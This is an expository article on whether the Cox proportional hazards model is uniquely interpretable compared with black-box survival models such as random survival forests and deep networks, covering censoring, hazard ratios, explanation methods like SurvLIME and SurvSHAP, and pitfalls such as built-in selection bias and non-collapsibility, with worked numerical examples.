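# Explaining black-box survival models, and the claim that only the Cox model is interpretable

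## What a survival model predicts and what it means to explain it

Survival analysis is the statistical study of the time until an event happens. In medicine the event is usually death or a relapse, but engineers also use these methods to study machine failure. A survival model takes facts about a patient at the outset, such as age, tumour size or a hormone level, and predicts how the patient's chance of staying free of the event falls over time. Statisticians call these facts covariates, and machine-learning researchers call them features. The standard model has long been the Cox proportional hazards model, introduced in 1972. Two newer alternatives are the random survival forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a resampled version of the data, and the deep survival network, a neural network that learns from event times. Both can find patterns that nobody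 specified beforehand, but they have a reputation as black boxes, meaning that a person cannot follow the route from covariates to prediction by inspecting the model's parameters.

In March 2020, Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020) proposed a method for explaining black-box survival models in *SurvLIME*. They wrote that "only the Cox model has a simple explanation due to its linear relationship", and concluded that a Cox model could explain the predictions of forests and deep networks by approximating them. Before the journal version appeared in *Knowledge-Based Systems* that September, Kovalev and Utkin (2020) repeated the claim almost word for word in *Counterfactual explanation of machine learning survival models* to introduce a different explanation method.

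Later papers make milder versions of the claim. *Neural topic models with survival supervision* limits it to the models under comparison, and counts its own topic models as interpretable alongside the Cox model. *CoxSE* (2024) says the Cox model has long been favoured for its explainability, and that its deep-network extensions lost this advantage. *Survival Meets Classification* (2026) contrasts the Cox model with random survival forests in the same way. However, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, a 2025 review by Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, counts several other kinds of survival model as interpretable and calls the Cox model's supposed ease of interpretation a fallacy.

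Much of the 2020 claim depends on the words "only" and "therefore". A model can be easy to read without being the only such model or a good approximation of another model. The survey of models before the claim covers versions of the Cox model, support vector machines, neural networks and random survival forests, but does not mention single decision trees.

### Event times and censoring

In survival data, unlike other data, nobody sees the event for many patients, and this affects everything built on the data. In an invented example, doctors follow four patients for up to 60 months after cancer surgery.

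| Patient | Age | Positive lymph nodes | Months observed | Why observation ended | Time to relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 5 | 14 | Relapse | 14 months |
| B | 48 | 0 | 60 | Study closed | More than 60 months |
| C | 71 | 2 | 22 | Moved away | More than 22 months |
| D | 55 | 9 | 37 | Relapse | 37 months |

Patients B and C are censored, meaning their follow-up ended before a relapse, so the data give only a lower limit on their time to relapse. Leaving them out gives an average time to relapse of 25.5 months, which is too short. Treating their last visits as relapses gives 33.25 months, which is still too short because both patients stayed relapse-free for longer than the table shows.

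In many survival datasets, most subjects are censored. The review by Langbein and colleagues uses German breast cancer data as its worked example. Of the 686 women in the data, 299 had a recorded event, so more than half are censored. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 23-year study of prostate cancer in which 68 to 80 percent of the men did not die of the disease.

Survival models count each patient for as long as that patient is observed. Patient C contributes 22 relapse-free months and then drops out of the calculation. This is valid only if the people who leave resemble the people who stay, at least among patients with the same covariates. Lillelund and colleagues give the example of tumour grade, which may influence both survival and the chance that a patient is lost to follow-up. This doesn't distort the predictions if the model includes tumour grade and leaving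 is unrelated to survival among patients of the same grade. But if patients stop coming because they feel worse, in a way that no covariate captures, the predictions will be off, and researchers generally can't detect this from the data.

### From hazard to survival curve

Three functions of time describe a patient's prospects, and each determines the other two.

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event happens at time t among those it has not yet happened to. It has a unit, such as "per month", and it can rise and fall: the hazard of death after major surgery may be high for some weeks and then drop. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up from the start to time t, or in symbols the integral of h from 0 to t. The link between them is

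S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

Suppose a patient's hazard of relapse is 0.03 per month in the first year and 0.01 per month afterwards. After 24 months the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.03 + 12 × 0.01 = 0.48, and the probability of remaining free of relapse is exp(−0.48), or about 62 percent. After ten years the cumulative hazard is 1.44 and the survival probability is about 24 percent. Because a cumulative hazard can exceed 1, it is not a probability, although Kovalev and colleagues loosely describe it as one.

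The Cox model puts the covariates into the hazard:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ).

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that all patients share, and the weighted sum of the covariates x is the patient's log-risk score. That sum is the "linear relationship" in the 2020 claim.

### Why a curve is harder to explain than a number

Most explanation tools were developed for models that return one number, such as the probability that a loan applicant will default. LIME, the method that SurvLIME extends, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, collects the black box's output for each copy, and fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. SHAP, another popular tool, takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. Both tools require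 each prediction to be a single number. A survival model returns a function of time, so Kovalev and colleagues argued that LIME could not be applied to it without modification.

One option is to reduce the curve to a single number before explaining it. *Survival Meets Classification* converts the survival model's output into a yes-or-no prediction and applies SHAP to that. Kovalev and Utkin used the mean time to the event, which equals the area under the survival curve. Part of this area lies beyond the end of follow-up, so the mean depends partly on extrapolation. Any single number also discards information about the curve. For example, two patients may each have a 50 percent chance of reaching three years without the event, but one faces most of the danger in the first months and the other in the third year. An explanation of the three-year probability cannot show this difference, which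 may be what their doctors most need to know.

The alternative is to keep the curve and explain it point by point. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) does this for neural networks by computing a separate contribution for each feature at each time point. With eight features and 100 time points, one patient's explanation has 800 numbers, which need to be plotted to be readable.

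An effect can be constant on the hazard but change over time on the survival probability. The patient in the worked example has a 97 percent chance of being relapse-free after one month, 70 percent after a year and 24 percent after ten years. For a second patient whose hazard is always twice as high, the chances are 94, 49 and 6 percent. The hazard ratio, the factor by which the two hazards differ, is 2 throughout, but the gap in survival probability grows from 3 points to 21 and then shrinks to 18. Anyone explaining a survival model therefore has to state which function they are explaining.

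*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves that the survival function of a plain Cox model contains interactions between covariates, even when the log-risk score is a simple sum and the covariates are independent. For example, how much a large tumour lowers the survival probability depends on how high the patient's risk already was. A list with one separate contribution per covariate cannot fully express this dependence.

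### Kinds of explanation

*An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) distinguishes two ways to get a survival model that people can understand. The first is to build an inherently interpretable model, whose own parameters or structure serve as the explanation. In a small decision tree, for example, a reader can trace a patient through two or three questions to a group with its own survival curve. The second is to train whichever model predicts best and then apply a separate procedure, such as LIME or SHAP, to produce a post hoc explanation. Unlike the tree's questions, which are part of the model itself, a post hoc explanation can be wrong about how the model works.

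An explanation can be global, describing a model's behaviour across all patients, or local, describing a single prediction. Using the German breast cancer data, Langbein and colleagues measured global importance in their review by shuffling one covariate at a time and recording how much the prediction error grew. The number of positive lymph nodes and the progesterone receptor level ranked highest for both a Cox model and a random survival forest. For one woman, a local method attributed the forest's worse-than-average survival curve to her 30 positive nodes, her progesterone receptor level of zero and her age of 80. All three covariates also rank near the top globally for the forest, but the global ranking does not show whether a covariate raised or lowered her curve.

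Explaining a model is easily confused with explaining the disease. Suppose a blood marker has no influence on relapse and the model ignores it, but the marker tends to be high in patients with large tumours. Methods that are "true to the model", in the phrase that Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues use, give the marker no credit for a prediction. Methods that are "true to the data" give it some, because an observer who knows the marker level can infer something about the tumour and hence about the outlook. Either answer can be right, depending on whether the question is about the model or the patients.

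Neither answer shows what would happen if a doctor intervened. Kovalev and Utkin illustrate their method with a patient who is told that treatment failed because the dose was one tablet, and that three tablets would have made the mean time to event as long as required. In their review, Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues rightly object to this example. The method finds a change in the patient's record that would change the model's prediction. It doesn't establish the causal claim that more tablets would have helped, because patients on three tablets may have differed from patients on one in many other ways.

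SurvLIME relies on a post hoc explanation called a surrogate, a simple model fitted to the predictions of a complex one in order to explain it. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate reproduces those predictions, whereas accuracy measures how well predictions match what happened to patients. If a forest gives a patient a 70 percent chance of going two years without relapse and the surrogate gives 69 percent, fidelity at that point is high, even if the patient relapses in the first month. If the surrogate gives 45 percent, its coefficients don't explain the forest's prediction, however easy they are to read. The simplicity of the Cox model therefore cannot by itself justify using it to explain a forest. It must also fit the forest's predictions well, and this has to be checked for each black box and, with a local surrogate, for each patient. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues point out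 in their review that if a readable model could copy the black box everywhere, there would be little reason to keep the black box.

### Two scores for accuracy

Researchers usually compare survival models using two scores. The C-index, or concordance index, is the share of comparable patient pairs whose order of events the model predicts correctly. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A pair is comparable if one patient had the event while the other was still under observation. In the table above, patient A relapsed first and forms a comparable pair with each of the other three, and D forms one with B, which makes four pairs. C and D are not comparable because C left at 22 months and might have relapsed before or after D. A model that ranks the patients D, A, B, C from highest risk to lowest gets three of the four pairs right and scores 0.75.

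The C-index measures how well a model ranks patients and ignores the size of the predictions. As Lillelund and colleagues point out, doubling every patient's predicted time to the event changes neither the ranking nor the C-index. Similarly, if a model gives 100 patients a 70 percent chance of surviving the year and only 50 survive, that gap doesn't lower its C-index.

The integrated Brier score does penalize such errors. At a given time, it takes the squared difference between the predicted survival probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient is still event-free and 0 otherwise. If a model predicts 24-month survival probabilities of 0.6 for patient A, who has had the event by then, and 0.8 for patient B, who has not, A contributes 0.36 and B contributes 0.04. Averaging over patients and then over time gives the integrated score, and lower is better. Patient C's status at 24 months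 is unknown, so the usual method gives extra weight to patients who are still under observation. This weighting again relies on the assumption that patients who leave resemble those who stay.

The C-index is still the dominant measure. Lillelund and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than 80 percent of survival studies used it as their main measure, and *The C-index illusion* (2026) describes the same reliance outside medicine. Lillelund and colleagues also reviewed 92 papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72 percent relied on measures that did not match their stated aim, often without stating what they assumed about censoring.

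## Why the Cox model counts as explainable

In the Cox model, h(t|x) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ), the baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard of a patient whose covariates are all zero. Raising one covariate by one unit, with the others unchanged, multiplies the hazard at every time t by exp(b), the covariate's hazard ratio. People who call the Cox model self-explanatory usually have a table of these ratios in mind.

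Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, left the shape of the baseline hazard unspecified because he was mainly interested in the coefficients. He wanted a formula for how the hazard depends on the covariates "so that our conclusions about that dependence are expressed concisely", but said that any such formula was provisional and needed checking against the data.

### Estimating the coefficients without the baseline

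Cox estimated the coefficients without knowing the baseline hazard by looking only at the moments when events happen. A stretch of time without events carries no information about the coefficients, since the baseline hazard might have been zero throughout it. For each event, Cox's method calculates the probability that this patient, out of everyone still under observation, would be the one to have it. This probability is the patient's own hazard divided by the sum of the hazards of everyone at risk. All of these hazards contain the same factor h₀(t), which cancels and leaves only the covariates and coefficients. The product of these probabilities over all events is the partial likelihood, and the estimated coefficients are the ones that maximize it.

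The four invented cancer patients from the previous section are enough to show the calculation, with positive lymph nodes as the only covariate. Patient A (five nodes) relapsed at 14 months, when all four were at risk. Patient D (nine nodes) relapsed at 37 months, when only B (no nodes) was left for comparison, because C (two nodes) had moved away. The partial likelihood is

L(b) = exp(5b) / [exp(5b) + 1 + exp(2b) + exp(9b)] × exp(9b) / [exp(9b) + 1].

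If nodes made no difference, b would be 0 and L would be 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. At b = 0.2, L is 0.207, which is close to its maximum. At b = 0.5, L falls to 0.114, because with such a strong effect D would be expected to relapse before A. The estimate of b is therefore about 0.2 per node, a hazard ratio of 1.22. Two relapses are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the procedure is the same with thousands.

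The number of months doesn't appear in the formula. If A had relapsed after 3 months instead of 14, the estimate would be the same, because it depends only on the order of events and the set of patients at risk.

Predicting a survival curve does require the baseline hazard. Norman Breslow proposed the estimate now in common use in the published discussion of Cox's paper (Lin, 2007, *On the Breslow estimator*). At each event time, the cumulative baseline hazard jumps by 1 divided by the sum of exp(log-risk score) over everyone at risk. With b = 0.2, the jumps are 0.089 at month 14 and 0.142 at month 37, which add up to 0.231. The probability of being relapse-free just after month 37 is then exp(−0.231), or 79 percent, for a patient without positive nodes. For a patient with five positive nodes, the cumulative hazard is exp(1) = 2.72 times as large, and the probability is 53 percent.

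### One patient's prediction

Suppose a Cox model has a coefficient of 0.69 for smoking and 0.03 per year of age, and the reference patient is a non-smoker aged 60. A smoker aged 70 has a log-risk score of 0.69 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.99, and exp(0.99) is about 2.7, so this patient's hazard is 2.7 times the reference hazard throughout follow-up. Smoking multiplies the hazard by 2.0, and the ten extra years multiply it by 1.35.

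If the reference patient has a 90 percent chance of surviving five years, the cumulative baseline hazard at five years is −ln(0.9) = 0.105. Multiplying by 2.7 gives 0.284, and exp(−0.284) is about 0.75, so the smoker's five-year survival is about 75 percent. Raising 0.90 to the power 2.7 gives the same result.

Anyone with a calculator can repeat this calculation. The two-covariate model therefore easily meets the strictest standard of transparency that Lipton (2016) considers in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which is that a person can work through every step from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time.

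### The argument in premises

The case for calling the Cox model interpretable can be set out as follows.

1. Each covariate has one number, its coefficient.
2. The covariates' contributions, each a coefficient times a value, add up on the log-hazard scale.
3. No contribution changes during follow-up.
4. Therefore the coefficients explain how the model makes one patient's hazard differ from another's.

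The Cox model has one coefficient per covariate, and the covariates' contributions can be added, because the model is linear: its log-risk score is a weighted sum. The effects are constant over time because of the proportional hazards assumption. A model can have either property without the other. If a neural network f(x) replaces the weighted sum, the hazard becomes h₀(t) × exp(f(x)). Hazard ratios are still constant over time, but there is no longer one coefficient per covariate. If the coefficients vary with time instead, the log-hazard is still linear in the covariates at every moment, but no single number can describe the effect of smoking if its hazard ratio is, for example, 3 in the first year and 1 afterwards.

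Cox noted in his paper that another known function could replace the weighted sum, and that covariates could depend on time. The argument for interpretability therefore covers only the simplest version of his model, although this is the version most people mean by "the Cox model".

Linearity is the only reason given for the 2020 claim. But when Kovalev and colleagues describe how SurvLIME works, they also rely on the log-risk score not depending on time, which lets them treat time and covariates separately. Other descriptions of the Cox model treat linearity and this time-independence as distinct properties. The review by Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues lists both among the model's key properties. *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability* (Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl, 2025) describes the Cox model as a linear regression on the log-hazard and lists proportional hazards as a further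 feature.

Researchers can also test whether the hazard ratio is constant over time. Cox did so with data on 42 leukaemia patients, half on the drug 6-MP and half in a control group. He estimated a coefficient of 1.65 for the control group, so its hazard of relapse was 5.21 times that of the treated group, with 95 percent limits of roughly 2.2 and 13.5. He then added a second coefficient that let this ratio drift over time, and it barely improved the fit. With so few patients, this result rules out only a fairly marked drift.

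None of the premises mentions the unspecified baseline hazard, which distinguishes the Cox model from other proportional hazards models. A model with the same weighted sum and a fixed formula for the baseline would also satisfy every premise, so the argument supports the claim that the Cox model is interpretable, but not that it is the only interpretable survival model.

### Conditions on the argument

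Researchers disagree about how interpretable the Cox model is. Shamsutdinova and colleagues call it "intrinsically transparent", but Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022) call it only "semi-interpretable" in *SurvSHAP(t)*, which introduces a method for dividing a predicted survival curve among the covariates. They also point out that the Cox model performs worse when covariates are numerous or correlated. Lipton rejects the idea that linear models are interpretable by nature, and argues that a linear model with enough inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

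The argument works when a model has few covariates, measured in units the reader understands. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) rules out engineered or anonymous features for this reason. A doctor can make sense of a coefficient of 0.03 per year of age, but hardly of one of 0.4 per unit of a score that an algorithm computed from 50 laboratory values.

The covariates should also not be strongly correlated, and the model should not leave out important interactions. If either condition fails, the formula is still easy to read, but its coefficients can be misleading. Suppose a model includes tumour diameter in centimetres twice, once from ultrasound and once from MRI. Coefficients of 0.2 and 0.2 give the same predictions as 0.5 and −0.1 whenever the two scans agree, but the second pair makes a larger tumour on MRI appear protective. In an example from Lipton, the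 association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

**Gene expression.** These problems occur together when the covariates are measurements of gene activity. With more covariates than patients, the partial likelihood has no unique best set of coefficients. The usual remedy is the lasso, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values from the log partial likelihood. This penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) presents the lasso as a way to simplify linear models, and describes those with hundreds of features and complex interactions as hard to interpret.

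The lasso shortens the list, but another sample of patients may produce a different one. In *Comparison of Variable Selection Methods for Time-to-Event Data in High-Dimensional Settings*, Gilhodes, Dalenc and colleagues (2020) compared six selection methods, five of them based on the Cox model, using data on 614 breast cancer patients and 1,689 gene probes. With two thirds of the patients as training data, a standard lasso kept 54 probes and a stricter version kept 13. When they repeated the selection on 100 random training sets, half of the selected probes appeared in fewer than 5 percent of them. This may be partly because the lasso tends to pick one gene more or less at random from a highly correlated group. The lists were much steadier in simulations with more than 500 training patients and simpler correlations. But in the real data, a doctor reading the 54 coefficients would see only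 one of many possible explanations.

The problem is worse when there are few events. *WWOX/HIF1A Balance Delineates Context-Dependent Molecular States in Breast Cancer Subtypes* (2026) analyzed data from 390 patients but only 22 events. The lasso kept nine predictors, six of them genes, and a Cox model refitted with those nine gave advanced stage a hazard ratio of 2.78, with a 95 percent interval from 1.24 to 6.23. The researchers call such estimates exploratory. The hazard ratio is easy to read, but the data are compatible with either a modest effect or a very large one.

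A straight line describes the effect of some covariates poorly. For example, both very low and very high body weight may raise the hazard. Statisticians can replace the term b × weight with a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. Its coefficients don't mean much individually, so the reader has to look at a plot of the curve. There is no longer a single hazard ratio per kilogram, because going from 50 to 60 kilograms may lower the hazard while going from 90 to 100 raises it. The covariates' contributions still add up and still don't change over time. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* says that additive models in general keep much of a linear model's readability because they contain no interactions.

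**Product terms.** An interaction on the log-hazard scale means that the effect of one covariate depends on the value of another. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues explain that, in a Cox model, this is a departure from multiplying hazard ratios. Without an interaction, the smoker's factor of 2.0 and the age factor of 1.35 multiply. To include an interaction, the modeller adds a product such as 0.02 × smoking × (age − 60). The coefficient for smoking is then 0.69 only at age 60. It is effectively 0.49 at age 50 and 0.89 at age 70, so the hazard ratio for smoking rises from 1.6 to 2.4 between those ages.

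If the modeller chooses 50 as the reference age, the coefficient for smoking changes from 0.69 to 0.49 without changing the predictions. A reader who takes this coefficient as "the effect of smoking" will be wrong with either reference age. Leaving out the product term makes the table simple again, but if the interaction is real, the single coefficient understates the effect at some ages and overstates it at others.

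### Why the largest coefficient need not matter most

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes linear models as readable because the sign and magnitude of each weight directly indicate a feature's contribution. This is true of the sign, but the magnitude depends on the feature's unit. In the smoking example, the coefficient for age is 0.03 per year, 0.30 per decade or 0.0025 per month, all in the same model. Smoking has a coefficient of 0.69, but an age difference of 30 years contributes 0.90. Kovalev and colleagues nevertheless treat the features with the largest coefficients as the most important, which makes sense only if the covariates are on comparable scales.

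Krzyziński and colleagues object to comparing bare coefficients for this reason. For a given patient, they rank covariates by the absolute value of the coefficient times the covariate's value. This solves the problem of units, because switching from years to months divides the coefficient by 12 and multiplies the value by 12. However, the ranking still depends on where the scale starts. For the 70-year-old smoker, age contributes 70 × 0.03 = 2.1 if it is measured from birth, well ahead of smoking. If it is measured from 60, age contributes 0.3 and comes second. The predictions are identical in both cases because the baseline hazard absorbs the difference.

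Comparing the patient with a specific reference patient removes this ambiguity. The 70-year-old smoker's log-hazard is 0.99 higher than a 60-year-old non-smoker's, with 0.69 of the difference due to smoking and 0.30 to age. These values don't depend on the units or where the scale starts. If the reference is a 40-year-old non-smoker instead, smoking still contributes 0.69, but age contributes 0.90.

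## What Cox coefficients leave unexplained

A person with a calculator can work out a small Cox model's prediction from the covariates and still misread its coefficients. For example, a doctor who sees a hazard ratio of 0.5 for a treatment may conclude that it halves each patient's risk of dying throughout follow-up. That conclusion can be wrong even when the model was fitted correctly.

### Interactions that come from the scale

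Contributions in a Cox model add up on the log-hazard scale, but patients and doctors usually ask about survival probabilities. If a model has two risk factors, each with a hazard ratio of 2, and no product term, a patient with both factors has four times the reference hazard. When the reference patient has a 90 percent chance of survival, this patient's chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

| | Early in follow-up | Later in follow-up |
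|---|---|---|
| Survival with neither factor | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Survival with one factor | 0.810 | 0.250 |
| Survival with both factors | 0.656 | 0.063 |
| Survival with both, if the two losses simply added up | 0.720 | 0.000 |
| Interaction | −0.064 | +0.063 |

Early on, one factor alone lowers survival by 9 percentage points, and adding the other lowers it by another 15. Later, the first factor lowers survival by 25 points and the second by only 19, because a patient with one factor has only a 25 percent chance of survival to begin with. Someone reading the survival curves might conclude that the factors strengthen each other's effects at first and weaken them later. This apparent interaction changes sign when reference survival falls to about 0.62, although the two coefficients stay the same.

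The two-factor example is an instance of Proposition 3.5 in the 2026 paper by Langbein and colleagues, which establishes such interactions on the hazard scale as well as the survival scale. For two covariates, the interaction on the hazard scale is

h₀(t) × (exp(b₁x₁) − average of exp(b₁x₁)) × (exp(b₂x₂) − average of exp(b₂x₂)).

If each factor doubles the hazard and half the patients have each one, each factor multiplies the hazard by 1.5 on average. For a patient with both, the interaction is (2 − 1.5) × (2 − 1.5) = 0.25 times the baseline hazard. The average hazard is 2.25 times the baseline, and each factor adds 0.75 on its own, for a total of 3.75. The patient's hazard is 4 times the baseline, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.25.

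The proof is complete for the hazard. For the survival function, it relies on survival being a strictly monotone function of the cumulative hazard. Monotonicity is not quite enough, because the logarithm is also monotone and removes the interaction. The conclusion still holds in the two-factor example, except at the moment when the sign changes.

The researchers also checked the result on simulated data with three independent covariates and no interactions in the log-risk score. For one simulated patient, pairs of covariates still contributed to the hazard and survival functions beyond their individual effects. These contributions cannot be due to estimation error, because the calculation used the true functions rather than a fitted model. The paper introduces SurvSHAP-IQ to measure such contributions in practice.

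The choice of scale also matters for treatment decisions. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) describes an invented trial of endocrine therapy for breast cancer in which the hazard ratio is 0.5 for all patients. Without treatment, the yearly probability of recurrence or death is 2.5 percent for patients with no other illness and 7.5 percent for the rest. After five years, treatment has raised survival by 5.8 percentage points in the healthier group and 14.9 in the other. Calculating these gains from a Cox model requires the baseline hazard, which a table of hazard ratios does not include.

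A hazard ratio of 0.5 also doesn't mean that treatment halves the risk of recurrence or death. In another of their examples, the yearly probability is 5 percent without treatment and 2.5 percent with it. The ratio of the risks is 0.53 over five years and would be 0.62 over 20 years. The hazard ratio and the risk ratio are close only while events are rare.

### A treatment that helps early and harms late

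In their review, Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with up to five years of follow-up. About half received a treatment that helps at first and harms later, as an invasive cancer therapy might. The log hazard ratio for treatment at time t is −2.5 + 5t, so the hazard ratio is 0.08 at the start, 1 at t = 0.5 and about 12 at t = 1.

A Cox model and a random survival forest, trained on part of the data, each predicted two survival curves for every patient in the test set, one with treatment and one without, leaving the other covariates unchanged. In the forest's predictions, the average curve with treatment started above the average curve without it and crossed below it before t = 3. The Cox model's curves could not cross, because a constant hazard ratio keeps one curve above the other. Its single treatment coefficient therefore did not show the reversal. The two models had similar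 Brier scores, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the problem either.

According to the simulation's formula, treatment starts to raise the hazard at t = 0.5, but the true survival curves cross only at about t = 1.3. Between those times, treated patients die at a higher rate than untreated ones, yet more of them are still alive because of the early benefit. When the treatment becomes harmful therefore depends on whether harm means a higher current death rate or a lower chance of having survived so far.

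This simulation is a fair criticism of the plain Cox model, but less so of Cox models in general. The reversal is so extreme that a routine check of the proportional hazards assumption would very likely have caught it. The analyst could then have added a second coefficient that lets the hazard ratio change over time, as Cox did with his leukaemia data. The extended model would match the truth exactly here, and its two coefficients, −2.5 and 5, would be much easier to read than a forest. The forest's advantage is that the analyst doesn't have to suspect a reversal beforehand.

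When the true hazard ratio varies over time, the single fitted ratio is a kind of average. Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda (2026), in *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates*, note that with one yes-or-no covariate, this ratio is a weighted average over follow-up, with weights that depend partly on censoring. Two trials of the same treatment can therefore produce different hazard ratios because one closed earlier.

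A change over time can also be attributed to the wrong covariate. In an example from Langbein et al. (2026), the log-risk score is x₁² + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂²t. Only the last term, an interaction between x₁ and x₂, depends on time. But x₂² averages 1, so the average effect of x₁ is x₁² + t·x₁ − 1, which also changes over time. A reader who sees this change might look for a reason that x₁ itself matters more or less over time, when the cause is its interaction with x₂.

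### Built-in selection

The observed hazard ratio can change during follow-up even if a treatment has the same effect on every patient's hazard throughout. In a hypothetical randomized trial, half the patients have a yearly hazard of death of 1.0 and the other half 0.1, because of an undiscovered gene. Treatment halves every patient's hazard for as long as they live. Researchers can observe only the last three columns of this table.

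| Years | High-risk share of untreated survivors | High-risk share of treated survivors | Hazard, untreated | Hazard, treated | Observed hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.550 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 29% | 39% | 0.360 | 0.225 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 14% | 29% | 0.228 | 0.180 | 0.79 |
| 3.5 | 4% | 17% | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.55 |

High-risk patients die sooner in both groups, and soonest without treatment. After two years they make up 14 percent of the untreated survivors and 29 percent of the treated survivors, because the treatment has kept more of them alive. The untreated hazard is then 0.14 × 1.0 + 0.86 × 0.1, or about 0.23, and the treated hazard is 0.29 × 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.05, or about 0.18. Their ratio is 0.79.

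The researchers would probably conclude that the treatment wears off during the first three years. By year ten, when almost all the high-risk patients in both groups have died, it would seem to be working again, although the treatment did not wear off or start working again in any patient in the trial.

Epidemiologists call this built-in selection bias, and call the unmeasured differences between patients frailty. Randomization balances frailty at the start of a trial, but a hazard concerns only people still at risk, and treatment affects who they are. Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda show that the observed hazard ratio equals the hazard ratio within each frailty level multiplied by a correction, which is the average frailty of treated survivors divided by that of untreated survivors. In the example, the correction after two years is 0.360/0.228 = 1.58, so the observed hazard ratio is 0.5 × 1.58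 = 0.79.

The pattern over time depends on how frailty varies among patients, which nobody can observe directly. For frailty that follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance θ, the observed hazard ratio is

exp(b) × (1 + θH₀(t)) / (1 + θH₀(t) × exp(b)),

where H₀(t) is the cumulative baseline hazard. With a true ratio of 0.5 and θ = 1, the observed ratio is 0.67 when H₀(t) reaches 1 and 0.83 when it reaches 4. It keeps rising towards 1 and never turns back.

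The hazard ratio can also drift away from 1. In one of Dumas and Stensrud's invented trials, endocrine therapy halves the hazard for patients with hormone-receptor positive tumours but has no effect on those with receptor-negative tumours, who have a worse outlook. The overall hazard ratio falls from 0.83 in the first year to 0.78 in the fifth because the patients the therapy cannot help die or relapse sooner, not because the therapy becomes more effective.

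This matters less when the event is rare. If all the hazards in the gene example were a hundred times smaller, the observed ratio after two years would be 0.502, because hardly anyone would have died. In *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) say they deliberately contrived a similar example, in which the event is common and one unmeasured factor multiplies the hazard by five. They add that the distortion is smaller when events are rare or frailty is modest.

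A treatment with no effect on anyone's hazard causes no such selection. According to Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda, leaving out a frailty factor unrelated to treatment therefore doesn't invalidate the usual test of whether the treatment has any effect, although it makes real effects harder to detect. A clearly non-zero coefficient in a randomized trial is still evidence that the treatment has an effect, but the size and timing of that effect for a given patient become uncertain.

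### Non-collapsibility

In the gene example, the hazard ratio after two years is 0.50 in both the high-risk and low-risk groups, but 0.79 overall. Most people would expect the overall value to lie within the range of the group values. A measure is called non-collapsible if its overall value can fall outside that range.

When the treatment effect is measured as a difference in survival probability, the overall effect is, as expected, the average of the effects in the two risk groups, because half the patients started in each group. After two years, treatment has raised survival from 13.5 to 36.8 percent among high-risk patients (a gain of 23.3 points) and from 81.9 to 90.5 percent among low-risk patients (8.6 points). Overall survival rises from 47.7 to 63.6 percent, a gain of 15.9 points.

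Non-collapsibility is different from confounding. In the vaccination example from the previous section, the coefficient changed because the omitted covariates were related to both vaccination and flu risk. In the gene example, the gene is unrelated to who receives treatment, but if researchers discovered it and added it to their Cox model, the hazard ratio for treatment would still move to 0.50. Omitting such a covariate generally pulls the treatment coefficient towards zero.

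Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda showed this with 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients each. The true coefficient was −0.6, but a Cox model without the frailty covariate gave estimates that were clearly closer to zero. A version whose coefficient could vary over time followed the observed hazard ratio well except at the very beginning, when events were scarce. However, the observed hazard ratio still did not describe the effect on any one patient's hazard.

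A Cox coefficient depends on which other covariates are in the model, even if none of them is a confounder. One model may give smoking a hazard ratio of 1.8 and another 2.1, and both may correctly describe the same population, so comparing coefficients requires first comparing the models' covariates. Dumas and Stensrud point out that this makes observational studies, which usually adjust for several covariates, hard to compare with randomized trials that adjust for none.

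### The dispute over causal meaning

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán brought these problems to wide attention in his 2010 commentary *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*. He argued that a single hazard ratio can mislead because it depends on how long a study lasts. Separate ratios for each period can also mislead, because after the first deaths they compare groups of survivors who are no longer alike.

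*Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios* (Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen, 2018) developed the second point. It showed that a treatment can still be working after its hazard ratio rises from below 1 to 1, although this change is usually taken to mean that the treatment has stopped working. In a simulation of 20,000 patients, a fifth with low frailty and the rest with high frailty, the estimated hazard ratio was 0.51 up to time 4 and 1.03 after it. Among patients with the same frailty, the hazard ratio was between 0.33 and 0.80 throughout. The treatment appeared to have stopped working only because the treated survivors were frailer than the untreated ones.

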